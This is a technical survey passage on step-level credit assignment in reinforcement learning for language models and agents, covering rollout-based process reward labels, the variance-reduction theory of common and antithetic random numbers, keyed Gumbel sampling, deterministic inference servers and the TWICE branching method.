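Before VinePPO, *Math-Shepherd* (Wang and colleagues, late 2023) used rollouts for a different purpose, to train a *process reward model*, which scores the individual steps of a solution. It ran several continuations from each step and labelled the step according to their success rate. This avoided paying people to check millions of steps.

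Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tried this approach on a large scale and were disappointed. They labelled 860,000 solutions in two ways, by running eight continuations from each step and by asking a 72-billion-parameter model to check the steps. They also used about 264,000 solutions labelled by people. They trained a process reward model on each set and tested it on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions:

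| Source of the labels | GSM8K | Omni-MATH (hardest) | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Rollout labels did best on the easy problems and collapsed on the hard ones. In a different test the order was reversed. When the reward models had to pick the best of eight solutions, and only the final answer counted, the model trained on rollout labels averaged 65.9%, the judge's 65.3% and the human-labelled one 64.9%. (A simple majority vote among the eight answers scored 66.2%.)

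The two results are consistent if rollout labels measure the chance of reaching the right answer from a step, rather than whether the step itself is correct. A model can make a mistake and still reach the right answer because it notices the mistake later, because a second error cancels the first, or because the answer never depended on the faulty step. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) follow one such case in *Thought Anchors*. A model is asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It reasons that five base-16 digits of four bits each make twenty, which is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. The chance of a correct answer declines over several sentences, then jumps at the thirteenth, where the model decides to convert the number to decimal. The model eventually gives the correct answer, nineteen.

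Zhang and colleagues got their best results by calling a step correct if any of the eight continuations succeeded. Suppose a model recovers from a certain mistake 30% of the time. The chance that at least one of eight continuations recovers is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%, and the mistake is then labeled "correct". Hard problems produce the opposite error. If the model finishes a problem only 5% of the time after a sound step, all eight continuations fail with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%, and the step is labeled "wrong".

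A stricter threshold didn't solve this and made the reward models worse. Keeping only the solutions where the rollouts and the judge agreed on the location of the error left about 40% of the data, but the model trained on it did much better on ProcessBench than the one trained on all the rollout labels.

Rollouts measure the current policy's chance of success from a given piece of text, so the text's value changes if the policy improves, even though its correctness does not. This makes rollouts a poor substitute for a proof checker, but they suit VinePPO because the policy gradient depends on the current policy's value. VinePPO measures that value again at every update instead of training a fixed reward model on it.

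Training on step credit won't necessarily produce sound reasoning. A faulty shortcut that usually leads to the right answer gets positive credit, while a correct and necessary step can get none if the model would have taken it sooner or later anyway. Ensuring that the steps themselves are right requires another source of information.

### How many steps change the success rate?

Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most of their advantage estimates for MATH were at or near zero. In one of their examples, a five-step solution starts with a 40% chance of success. The first step, a remark that the left-hand side can be expanded, leaves that chance unchanged. The second step expands it and raises the chance to 100%, where it stays.

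Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) later measured this in longer reasoning. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, they ran fifty continuations from every step of solutions by Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They mostly measured the chance that a continuation would reach the same final answer as the original solution, whether or not that answer was correct. They counted a step as consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it moved this chance by more than 0.1. Such steps were relatively rare, and rarer still when the model reasoned at length before answering.

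The most striking example compares two remarks from the same solution to a geometry problem. The first raises the possibility of an error in setting up the problem, and the second of an error in the coordinates of point A. The first had no effect, while the second led the model to find a sign error and raised its chance of a correct answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models asked to identify the consequential steps from the text alone did better than a simple baseline, but fell well short of the best performance possible given the noise in the data.

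So few steps matter partly because many solutions are nearly decided at the start. With extended reasoning switched on, 61% of the 1.7-billion-parameter model's solutions had a better-than-even chance of being correct at every step, compared with 24% when it was off. Almost all solutions to the harder AIME competition problems had at least one consequential step, while those for GSM8K and MATH500 often had none. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) also points to the importance of the start, reporting a strong correlation between a model's first reasoning step and its final answer.

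Bogdan and colleagues studied which kinds of sentence in a solution most affect the final answer. They chose ten MATH problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, took one correct and one incorrect solution for each, and ran 100 continuations per sentence. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. Sentences that set a plan or reconsidered an earlier result had the largest effects. Calculations were the most common type, about a third of all sentences, but had smaller effects because an earlier decision had often determined them.

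The best-known percentages come from a different kind of experiment, in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025). It slightly alters the numbers in a step, makes the model answer immediately, and records how much the model's confidence in its original answer changes. On AIME problems, only 6.4% of the steps by a distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored above 0.3 on the paper's scale from 0 to 1, and 2.3% scored above 0.7. Larger models show the same pattern to a lesser degree. On MATH, about 35% of the steps by Kimi-K2.6, which has over a trillion parameters, had practically no effect, as did nearly 60% of those by Qwen3.6-35B.

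These figures are not advantages, and 2.3% is not the exact share of steps that deserve credit. Forcing an immediate answer misses steps whose benefit comes later, and Bogdan and colleagues found that it entirely missed the decisive thirteenth sentence in the binary-digits problem. Still, researchers using methods with quite different weaknesses have found that the effects are concentrated in a minority of steps.

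An estimator that treats all steps alike can give noisy credit to steps that change nothing. If the chance of success is 50% both before and after a step, and each value is estimated from nine continuations, the step's estimated credit has a standard deviation of 0.24. A long solution may contain hundreds of such steps. Du and colleagues had the same problem even with fifty continuations. Testing each step separately produced many false positives, so they looked for lasting shifts in the value over the whole solution instead. The noise disappears where success or failure is already certain, because all the continuations agree. This is one reason VinePPO can work as well as it does with so few of them.

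### From text to tools

The mathematical results depend on an unusually convenient environment. As Kazemnejad and colleagues point out, few environments can return to an intermediate state; the standard programming interface for reinforcement learning only resets to the beginning. In mathematical reasoning, however, restoring a text prefix takes almost no compute, and a server can then run thousands of continuations in parallel. VinePPO generated up to 30,000 tokens per second on eight GPUs.

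Zhang recommends measuring how much repeated runs from the same prefix differ and reporting this as a noise floor, because even a text restart may not be quite exact.

Some of the findings should carry over to agents. The estimator is the same, and a high value still doesn't make a step correct. For example, a coding agent can make a bad edit, later revert it, and still pass its tests. The critic's poor performance on late, varied prefixes may well be worse for agents, whose prefixes fill up with search results and error messages. It is also plausible that few of an agent's steps decide the outcome, but the measurements above come from written reasoning and don't establish this.

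Other findings depend on the setting. Rollout estimates improved towards the end of a solution because the model's own choices became more predictable, but a tool that fails at random doesn't become more predictable as the episode goes on. Restoring a prefix also takes more work in agent tasks than in text-only reasoning. Nine continuations from the middle of a coding task require nine copies of the repository at that point, including any uncommitted files and running processes. Each branch also has to run its own tool calls, so a one-minute test suite takes a minute in every branch, however fast the model generates text.

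## What does simulation theory say about shared and opposed random numbers?

Every continuation takes computing time, and an agent's continuations take more than most, so it matters how much we learn from each pair. People who simulate queues, factories and warehouses have long had the same problem. They want to know which of two designs is better, but every run is noisy. They do, however, control the random numbers that cause the noise.

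### Only the covariance can change

Let X be the outcome after the step taken and Y the outcome after the alternative. The variance of their difference is its average squared distance from its own mean:

Var(X − Y) = E[ ((X − E[X]) − (Y − E[Y]))² ]

Multiplying out the square gives

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), is the average of (X − E[X])(Y − E[Y]). It is positive if the two outcomes tend to be high together, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, point out that the first two terms depend only on how each outcome behaves on its own, so the two systems fix them. The experimenter controls only the covariance. Independent runs make it zero, and a positive covariance lowers the variance.

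The average difference, E[X] − E[Y], doesn't contain the covariance at all, so no coupling can bias it.

If each branch scores 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the covariance between two branches is the probability that both pass minus the product of their success rates. A coupling leaves those success rates unchanged, so it can change the covariance only by changing how often both branches pass.

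### Coupling a ten-point difference

In the earlier example, one step leads to a pass 55% of the time and the alternative 45% of the time. With independent random numbers, it took 198 pairs of rollouts for the 10-point gap to equal two standard errors.

Now suppose a single random number u, uniform between 0 and 1, determines everything after the step. The branch with the step taken passes if u is below 0.55, and the branch with the alternative passes if u is below 0.45. Both success rates are the same as before, but the step taken now passes whenever the alternative does, so the branches disagree only when u falls between 0.45 and 0.55. The difference D is 1 with probability 0.10 and otherwise 0, so its variance is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09.

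This is the best possible coupling. The worst one uses the same u, but the second branch passes when u is *above* 0.55. Its success rate is still 45%, but exactly one branch passes every time, and the variance is 0.99.

Real branches will usually be somewhere in between. Suppose the step taken wins 12% of the pairs, loses 2% and ties the rest:

| Coupling | Step taken wins | Alternative wins | Discordance | Variance | Pairs needed |
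|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 10% | 0% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 36 |
| In between | 12% | 2% | 0.14 | 0.13 | 52 |
| Independent | 30% | 20% | 0.505 | 0.495 | 198 |
| Worst possible | 55% | 45% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 396 |

The discordance, d, is the probability that the branches disagree. D² is 1 when they disagree and 0 when they agree, so its average is d. If the gap in success rates is δ, then

Var(D) = d − δ², and the number of pairs needed is 4(d − δ²)/δ² = 4d/δ² − 4

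The discordance is the share of wins plus the share of losses, and the gap is the share of wins minus the share of losses, so the discordance is never smaller than the gap. If one step is ten percentage points better than another, at least 10% of the pairs must disagree, however the random numbers are coupled. The discordance equals the gap only under a coupling in which the better step never loses.

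At the floor, the number of pairs is 4/δ − 4, which grows with the inverse of the gap rather than its inverse square. Success rates of 0.51 and 0.49 then require 196 pairs instead of about 5,000. Coupling therefore helps most when the gap is small, provided that the better step also loses a smaller share of pairs as the gap shrinks. If it still loses 2% of the pairs, a two-point gap requires 596.

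Two standard errors is a rough criterion when disagreements are this rare. Under the best coupling, we would expect only three or four disagreements in 36 pairs. But each one has the correct sign, and the chance of seeing none is only 2%.

The extra bookkeeping could in principle cancel the benefit. In the lecture slides *Efficiency-Improvement Techniques*, Haas (2020) compares methods by the variance of a run multiplied by the time it takes. By that measure, the in-between coupling is worth having unless sharing the draws makes a pair take almost four times as long.

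### Sharing a number is not enough

The worst coupling in the table also uses a common random number. Glasserman and Yao generalize this point with a result from measure theory. A suitable function of one uniform draw can generate practically any random object, including any joint behaviour of two systems, so a common random number can produce any possible covariance. They conclude that "common random numbers" is too broad a notion to be proved optimal.

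Taken literally, the notion is also too narrow, because any method that makes the outcomes depend on each other in the same way works just as well, even if it never reuses a seed. For example, one can generate X by any convenient method, then draw Y from its correct distribution given X.

The effect of sharing random numbers depends on how each system turns them into outcomes. The standard method is *inversion*, which sets X = F⁻¹(u), where F(x) is the probability that X is at most x, so a higher u never gives a lower X. If X and Y are single numbers and both performance measures increase with them, inverting the same u for both gives the largest possible covariance. This follows from the paper's Proposition 2.1, which Glasserman and Yao take from earlier work. The two thresholds at 0.55 and 0.45 are this coupling with the direction of u reversed, so no coupling gives a variance below 0.09.

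The best coupling is almost never known for a whole simulation, which uses thousands of random numbers. Glasserman and Yao narrow the problem by fixing the two programs that turn random numbers into events and allowing dependence only between numbers in the same position in the two simulations. Proposition 2.2 shows that identical numbers then give the largest covariance, provided that neither output ever goes down when one of its inputs goes up and that a mild continuity condition holds. In other words, if high numbers improve the outcome in both systems, it is best for both to get them at the same time.

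### When events change order

Many queues meet this condition. In a queue with one server and no priorities, customer n leaves at the time

departure(n) = service time(n) + max( arrival(n), departure(n − 1) )

A longer service or a later arrival can delay a departure but never make it earlier. Glasserman and Yao extend this to larger systems in which no event cancels another already scheduled, and swapping the order of events does not change which events can happen next. In these systems, sharing random numbers is sure to help when comparing event times, and it often helps when comparing waiting times and queue lengths.

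The second condition is easy to break, for example by letting two classes of customer join the same queue. Customers are served in order of arrival, so anything that speeds up the arrivals of one class delays the other. Shared random numbers may then *increase* the variance of a comparison between class 1 departures under one design and class 2 departures under another. If the designs differ only in their service times and the queue has unlimited room, the arrivals can't change order and sharing is safe again. Glasserman and Yao's advice is to "look at what happens when events change order".

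In *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers*, Wright and Ramsay (1979) ran experiments on a typical inventory model and found that shared random numbers induced a negative correlation between the policies and raised the variance of the comparison. This could happen if the same burst of demand reached one policy just after a delivery and the other just before one.

Language agents don't satisfy the conditions either. An agent that reads two pages in the opposite order will write something different afterwards, and may then make different tool calls. Similarly, if a search service will accept only one more request, a branch that uses it on a useless query can't then benefit from the request that helps the other branch.

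Another guarantee doesn't require outcomes to increase with the random numbers. Suppose the policy draws both steps independently from the same prefix, and both branches then use the same later draws u. Let m(u) be the average outcome under u over the steps the policy might have chosen. The covariance of the two outcomes is the variance of m(u), which can't be negative. *Cord* (2026) proves the equivalent result for a language model that fills in masked text. It compares several randomly chosen decoding settings on one prompt, and sharing the token-sampling noise between two of them reduces the variance of their difference by 2 Var[m(u)]. Sharing helps more when some draws tend to give better outcomes whichever step the agent takes.

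This guarantee holds on average over random pairs of steps, so a particular pair can still have a negative covariance, as the two classes of customer do. The guarantee also doesn't cover designs that force the alternative to differ from the step taken, because the two steps are then no longer independent draws.

### Which draw goes with which event?

Matching random draws to events across the two branches is called *synchronisation*. The results for increasing functions don't show whether synchronisation helps, because they hold without it. If both outputs increase with all of their inputs, the covariance can't be negative, even if the random numbers that generate arrivals in one queue generate service times in the other.

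Glasserman and Yao use a continuity argument instead. If corresponding events share their draws, the two systems' outputs converge as one system gradually becomes the other, and the variance of their difference goes to zero. If the draws are mismatched in a way that affects the output, the variance stays above some positive number however similar the systems become. So matching corresponding events is the best assignment for systems that are similar enough.

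This supports the usual advice to keep a separate stream of random numbers for each kind of event. L’Ecuyer, Nadeau-Chamard and colleagues (2021), in *Multiple Streams with Recurrence-Based, Counter-Based, and Splittable Random Number Generators*, recommend it for systems such as call centres, with one stream for each type of call and each type of service time. However, Wright and Ramsay found that separate streams usually, but not always, gave the largest reduction in variance.

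Matched streams can also ensure that every event happens at least as early in one system as in the other, on every run. Under Glasserman and Yao's conditions, this holds if, for every kind of delay, inversion always gives that system the shorter time for the same u. This corresponds to the best coupling in the table, where the better step never loses.

How quickly does the variance fall as two systems become more alike? Suppose they differ by a small change h in one parameter, such as the speed of a server:

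- With independent runs, the variance generally doesn't shrink with h.
- With shared numbers and an output that is continuous in the parameter, the variance goes to zero, though possibly slowly.
- If the output also never changes by more than some multiple of h (the multiple may vary between runs, within limits), the variance shrinks at least as fast as h².

In the last case, the number of pairs needed to detect the effect levels off as h shrinks instead of growing without limit, because the effect is roughly proportional to h and so its square shrinks as fast as the variance. Glasserman and Yao show that event times in their class of queues behave this way if the underlying service and arrival times do.

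A pass/fail reward can't achieve this, because the variance of the difference between two rewards is at least δ − δ², where δ is the gap in their means. For small gaps this bound is roughly δ, so the variance shrinks at best in proportion to the gap, not its square. The grader turns a smooth change into a jump from 0 to 1. A reward with partial credit might do better, but replacing one search query with another is rarely a small change.

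### Opposed draws

*Antithetic variates* are a different technique, which Hammersley and Morton introduced in 1956. They are for estimating one average more precisely. If X₁ and X₂ are two runs of the same system, then

Var( (X₁ + X₂)/2 ) = ½ Var(X) + ½ Cov(X₁, X₂)

The covariance now has a plus sign, so we want it to be negative. The standard method gives one run the number u and the other 1 − u. Both numbers are uniform, so each run on its own keeps its usual distribution, but a lucky draw in one is paired with an unlucky draw in the other.

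For an agent, the average might be V at some prefix. Suppose V is 0.45 and a run passes if its random number is below 0.45. One run uses u and the other uses 1 − u. Dong, Mnih and Tucker (2021) define an opposed pair of yes-or-no outcomes this way in *Coupled Gradient Estimators for Discrete Latent Variables*. The two runs can't both pass, because u and 1 − u can't both be below 0.45. Exactly one passes with probability 0.9, and otherwise both fail. Their average has a variance of 0.0225, compared with 0.124 for two independent runs. Matching that variance would take eleven independent runs.

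Opposed draws are the wrong choice for comparing two steps. If the step taken gets u and the alternative gets 1 − u, with thresholds of 0.55 and 0.45 as before, exactly one of them always passes. The difference between their outcomes then has a variance of 0.99, the highest in the table.

Even for a single average, opposed random numbers work only if higher numbers consistently help a run or consistently hurt it. Suppose instead that a run passes only when u falls in the middle 45% of the interval. Then 1 − u falls there whenever u does, so both runs always have the same outcome and the second adds no information. The variance of their average is 0.2475, twice that of an independent pair.

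In a queue, customers wait longer when service times are long and less when the gaps between arrivals are long. Haas gives a version that swaps the random numbers for arrivals and services in the second run instead of using 1 − u.

Token sampling has no such direction, because tokens have no natural order. To sample a token by inversion, one lays the possible tokens end to end along the interval from 0 to 1, each as wide as its probability, and picks the one that contains u. The order of the tokens determines which token is the "opposite" of which. *CARMS* (Dimitriev and Zhou, 2021) gives an example with three options, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. In that order, a draw of A is always paired with C. If they are reordered as A, C, B, a draw of A is always paired with B.

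Sorting the tokens from worst to best would restore the direction, but it requires knowing their values, which is what the rollouts are supposed to measure. It would also require a new sort at every token of the episode. Sorting by probability is easy, but a likely token isn't necessarily a good one.

Dimitriev and Zhou average over many orderings and reweight the samples to keep the gradient unbiased. Dong and colleagues turn each choice into a series of yes-or-no decisions, which also need an order. Both methods were built for models with many small discrete variables, where opposed draws help mainly by avoiding repeated values, which waste samples.

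### Using both at once

Since shared draws help with differences and opposed draws help with averages, it seems natural to combine them. We could run both steps with u, then run both again with 1 − u. In total this takes four runs, two after each step. The variance of the estimated gap depends on the success rates (these examples again use a single number and a threshold for each step):

| How the four runs get their draws | 0.55 against 0.45 | 0.30 against 0.20 |
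|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.248 | 0.185 |
| Opposed within each step, independent between steps | 0.045 | 0.120 |
| Shared between steps, two independent pairs | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Shared between steps, with opposed pairs | 0.090 | 0.040 |

In the first example, the combination is twice as noisy as either method alone. The steps disagree when u is between 0.45 and 0.55, and 1 − u is in that range exactly when u is, so the second pair always repeats the result of the first. In the second example, the steps disagree when u is between 0.20 and 0.30, while 1 − u is in that range only when u is between 0.70 and 0.80. The steps therefore never disagree in both pairs, and the combination is slightly better than sharing alone.

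*Antithetic Variates, Common Random Numbers and Optimal Computer Time Allocation in Simulation* (1975) reached the same conclusion for simple queues. Combining antithetic variates with common random numbers creates unwanted negative correlations between one system's run with u and the other's run with 1 − u, and none of the alternatives is always best. The paper recommends a few pilot runs to find which has the lowest variance.

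In 1978, Schruben and Margolin found a way around the conflict for experiments that compare several versions of a system. They divide the versions into two blocks, then give every version in one block the same random numbers and every version in the other block the opposed ones. Suppose an agent chooses query A or B and then page C or D. The combinations AC and BD get u, while AD and BC get 1 − u. The effect of the query is

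½ [ (AC − BD) + (AD − BC) ]

Both differences are between runs with the same draws, so shared luck cancels. The average of all four runs contains u and 1 − u equally, so opposed luck cancels there. This works if the runs are all about equally correlated, but it makes the interaction between the two choices, (AC + BD) − (AD + BC), harder to measure. The usual formulas for standard errors also assume independent runs. *Statistical Analysis for Use with the Schruben and Margolin Correlation Induction Strategy* (1987) provides replacements.

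### Opposed and spread-out draws in language models

Some recent work on language models uses the word "antithetic" for shared draws. A masked diffusion language model writes by filling in hidden tokens, and training it often requires the difference between two models' scores for the same text. Each score is estimated by hiding tokens at random. *LLaDA 1.5* (2025) hides the same tokens for both models and calls this antithetic sampling, but its proof assumes a positive correlation between the two estimates, so the technique is common random numbers. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) adopts the method but wrongly attributes its benefit to negative correlation instead of positive. The method is sound in both papers, but anyone searching this literature for opposed draws should check whether a paper's "antithetic" draws are actually shared.

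*Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (Jerge, Pelczar and Downes, 2026) is one of the few tests of truly opposed draws. The researchers trained a model on geometry problems with GRPO and added random noise to its internal state just before half of the attempts in each group. Plain GRPO averaged 52.0% on five other benchmarks. Independent noise raised the average to 53.0%, but noise in opposed pairs, +ε and −ε, lowered it to 50.1%. Jerge and colleagues conclude that the independent variation was itself the useful signal. They acknowledge another explanation, that the two halves of a pair partly cancel in the group's baseline. Nearly all of the drop below plain GRPO came from one benchmark, WeMath, which they describe as sensitive to outliers. The noise also affected only the first token of each answer, so the result is weak evidence about opposed draws for estimating V.

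A more promising approach is to spread the draws out instead of opposing them. *Stratified sampling* divides the interval from 0 to 1 into k equal parts and takes one draw from each. It doesn't require high draws to be consistently better or worse than low ones. For example, suppose the museum agent is about to choose between its two equally likely queries, which have success rates of 80% and 20%. Two independent continuations estimate V with a variance of 0.125. With one draw from each half of the interval, the two continuations always take different queries, and the variance falls to 0.08, all of which comes from what happens after the query.

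*Arithmetic Sampling* (Vilnis, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues, 2022) extends this to whole texts. Each possible first token gets a piece of the interval as wide as its probability. Each piece is then divided among the possible second tokens, and so on, until every complete text has its own piece. A single number selects a whole text, and evenly spread numbers select varied texts, each with its correct probability. *Quasi-random Multi-Sample Inference for Large Language Models* (Amballa, Parashar and colleagues, 2024) found that the method raised accuracy on GSM8K by 3 to 5 points when a vote among several sampled answers decided the result.

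*QuasiMoTTo* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to reinforcement learning and compared stratified draws with a *lattice*, in which the k numbers are spaced exactly 1/k apart and all shifted by the same random amount. On four kinds of puzzle, the lattice needed 25–47% fewer attempts than independent sampling to have the same chance of including a correct one. In GRPO training on mazes and Sudoku, spread-out draws reached the same accuracy in half as many steps, mainly because fewer groups had attempts that all passed or all failed.

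The gain depends on how hard the task is. If each attempt passes with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes can't exceed kp, however the attempts depend on each other. At p = 0.05, eight independent attempts all fail 66% of the time, and the best possible sampler can only reduce this to 60%. At p = 0.125, it could reduce the failure rate from 34% to zero. Li, Zhan and colleagues trained only on problems that the starting model solved at least once in 32 attempts but no more than 12.5% of the time, which is close to the ideal range.

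Their models had at most 2 billion parameters and wrote at most 280 tokens. Long agent episodes would probably benefit less. Eight evenly spaced numbers are an eighth of the interval apart, so they can spread out the agent's choices only until its text so far has a probability of about one in eight. It may take just a few uncertain tokens to reach that point, and the rest of the episode is then sampled with ordinary randomness. The same limit applies to continuations from a prefix, although there the first few tokens belong to the step being evaluated.

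*See Every Block Once* (2026) uses stratification where this limit doesn't arise. It trains masked diffusion models that generate text in blocks, and takes one sample from every block instead of choosing blocks at random. According to the paper, sampling the noisiest blocks more often would reduce the variance further, but the model would then hardly learn from the others.

Spreading out the steps themselves biases training, because the baseline then depends on the step it is compared with. In the stratified pair, a continuation that looks up Mara Lin's birthplace always has a sibling that searches for the museum again, so its credit averages +0.6, the uncorrected contrast between the two queries, instead of the advantage of +0.3. Li, Zhan and colleagues report that this bias made little difference in practice, but they suspect it is why stratified draws trained better than the lattice, which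 spreads the attempts more evenly. Sharing the draws that come *after* a step doesn't introduce this bias, as long as those draws don't affect the choice of step and only that step receives the credit.

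## How can two branches be given the same random draws, and what does it gain?

In a simulated queue, each random draw becomes a number such as a service time, and two queue designs can use the same draw for the same customer. In a language model, the draws select tokens. To couple two branches, we need a sampling method that tends to pick the same token when the model's probabilities are similar in both. Corresponding tokens must also use the same random draws, even when the two texts differ in length.

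### Turning noise into a token

At each position in a text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*. Dividing the scores by the temperature and applying a softmax turns them into probabilities. The *Gumbel-max trick* samples a token with exactly these probabilities:

1. Draw a separate uniform random number u between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary.
2. Turn each u into Gumbel noise, g = −log(−log u), and add it to that token's score (after dividing the score by the temperature).
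3. Take the token with the highest total.

This works because −log u behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens once a minute on average. Dividing it by a token's probability p gives the waiting time for an event that happens p times a minute on average. The token with the highest total is the one with the shortest divided time, so its event comes first. Each token's chance of coming first is its share of the total rate, which is p because the probabilities sum to 1.

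All the randomness is now in the noise. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), a method for generating altered versions of student writing, stores the noise, changes the model's input, and adds the stored noise to the new scores.

Suppose the museum agent has written "Mara Lin" in a search query and has three possible next words. The table adds the same noise to the log-probabilities in three different contexts (using log-probabilities instead of scores doesn't change the winner):

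| Next word | Noise | Total at 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | Total at 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | Total at 0.85, 0.08, 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| birthplace | −0.48 | −0.99 | −0.83 | **−0.64** |
| born | 1.50 | **0.30** | **−0.11** | −1.03 |
| biography | 0.37 | −1.94 | −1.94 | −2.29 |

The noise favours "born", which is picked in the first two contexts but not in the last, where it has become too unlikely. A formula that Surio and colleagues use in one of their proofs shows that, over many draws, shared noise picks the same word in the first two contexts 89% of the time. Independent noise does so 49% of the time, and no coupling could exceed 90%.

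Inversion, the standard method for numbers, can do much worse than Gumbel noise with tokens. If five equally likely tokens are laid end to end from 0 to 1, moving 0.1 of probability from the first to the last shifts every boundary between them. A shared uniform draw u then picks the same token in both branches only 60% of the time. Gumbel noise picks the same token 85% of the time, because each token has its own noise and there are no boundaries to shift.

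### Why one seed is not enough

If two branches start from the same seed but their queries differ in length, the corresponding tokens after the query get different noise. An ordinary generator returns the next number in its sequence each time it is called. Suppose the museum agent's original query is nine tokens long and the alternative is twelve. After the query, the branch with the longer text is three positions ahead in the sequence, so each of its tokens gets the noise that the other branch will use three tokens later.

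This is the problem with the placebo vaccine described earlier, which Buffalo and colleagues illustrate with a short program. For each person in a list, the program draws a random number to decide whether they catch a disease and, if they do, another to set the incubation time. Suppose person 1 falls ill without a vaccine but not with one. Without the vaccine, person 1 uses the first two draws, and the third decides whether person 2 is infected. With the vaccine, the program skips person 1's incubation draw, so the second draw decides instead, and person 2's health can change because of an injection that had no effect on them.

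Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, found that disease simulations with a shared seed lose much of their correlation after the first difference between them. According to Buffalo and colleagues, the misaligned draws can even produce a negative covariance, which makes the comparison noisier than it would be with independent seeds. Using separate streams for different kinds of event reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, since draws can still become misaligned within each stream.

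### Looking noise up by event

A *counter-based generator* avoids the problem because it has no position in a sequence. It is a fixed function that scrambles a seed and a key into a number that looks random:

noise = g(seed, key)

The key names the event, for example "infection, person 2". The program always gets the same number for that key, whatever else has happened in the run. Buffalo and colleagues call this property *execution invariance*, meaning that an event that occurs in both runs gets the same noise in both. Two common generators of this kind are Threefry, which is slightly faster than a standard sequential generator, and Philox, which takes about twice as long.

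A key must name the day as well as the person, or that person would get the same draws every day. It must also leave out anything that the change under study can affect, such as the current number of cases. This can rule out even a person's number in the simulation, because one extra birth renumbers everyone born later. Buffalo and colleagues therefore derive a child's identifier from the parent's. Klein and colleagues built a similar scheme for disease models, with a separate stream for each type of decision at each time step. In some applications it reached the same precision with less than a tenth as many simulations.

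The placebo also makes a good test. If a vaccine that does nothing changes the results, some events are getting the wrong noise. For a language agent, the equivalent test is a branch that repeats the original step. It should reproduce the rest of the episode token for token. Any mismatch proves that something is wrong, though a branch can pass even if some keys are wrong.

### Servers that don't repeat themselves

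A language agent can fail this test even with perfect keys. Replaying the noise reproduces a text only if the model's scores are also the same, and on a busy server they may not be. The server processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). That difference can change which of two tokens with almost equal totals is chosen, and every later token is then conditioned on a different text.

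Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, measured how often a model's output changes with load, meaning the number of problems it runs at once. They ran a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems 8 at a time, 64 at a time, and all at once. The model always chose the highest-scoring token, so there was no sampling noise. Changing the load changed the text of 790 solutions and the final answer of 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, it changed 484 texts and 16 answers.

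Most of the changed texts still led to the same answer, so the effect on outcomes is small. But even a small rate of disagreement matters when the effect of a step is small. In the earlier example, the number of pairs needed to detect a two-point gap tripled when the better step lost 2% of the pairs.

The remedy is to make the arithmetic for each request independent of the batch, but this can slow down inference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% for an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU, using SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. For larger models on four GPUs, Xin and colleagues found that deterministic mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per token as standard settings in SGLang, and 2.8 to 10.3 times as long in vLLM, another widely used program. Their own system took only 1.04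 to 1.17 times as long in serving tests. With fixed seeds, it reproduced all 512 sampled solutions bit for bit, at 84–92% of the normal throughput.

Some of the tools needed for coupling already exist. LMSYS describes a seeded sampler that generates Gumbel noise with a hash function and adds it to the scores. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* page, a request's seed works even when the deterministic mode is off. Results may still differ between machines. According to vLLM's *Reproducibility* page, outputs are not reproducible by default, and can be made so only on the same hardware and software version.

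Agent runs are harder to reproduce than single answers. In *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, Hu, Huang and colleagues document a deterministic mode for the training library verl, but it doesn't support agents that take several turns. Tool calls take a different amount of time in each run, so the agents' requests reach the server in a different order, which they consider inherent to multi-turn agents. Even if it is, the order shouldn't matter on a server whose results don't depend on the batch. Xin and colleagues name reinforcement learning for agents as their next target, so this remains to be tested.

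Step credit doesn't require exact reproduction. If rounding changes the text a branch generates, the branch is still an ordinary sample from the policy. The two branches become less correlated, but the average difference between them stays the same.

### How TWICE pairs the branches

Surio and colleagues combine keyed Gumbel noise with the "realised outcome minus one branch" estimator in a method called TWICE. They tested it mainly on agents that answer questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The search tool and the grader always respond in the same way to the same input, so policy noise is the only randomness in an episode. One training step works as follows:

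1. The agent attempts each question five times. Every token gets its noise from a key made up of the episode, the turn, the line within the turn, and the position within the line.
2. At some of the turns, chosen by a budget rule, the policy draws an alternative turn with fresh noise. (With the original noise, it would write the original turn again.)
3. If the alternative is identical to the original, its credit is zero and the branch ends there. If it finds the same documents, the outcome differs only 4.1% of the time, so the method continues a random quarter of these branches and multiplies their credit by four.
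4. Any other branch continues to the end, and each later turn gets the noise of the turn with the same number in the realised episode.
5. The credit for the branched turn is D = R − R′. Training rescales D and adds it to GRPO's score for the episode. Turns without a branch keep the GRPO score alone.

The keys realign the noise when the branches differ in length. The first token of the next turn gets the same noise in both branches, however long the alternative query is. If lines within a turn differ in length, the noise lines up again at the next line break. The keyed sampler adds 1.8% to the generation time of a 7-billion-parameter model.

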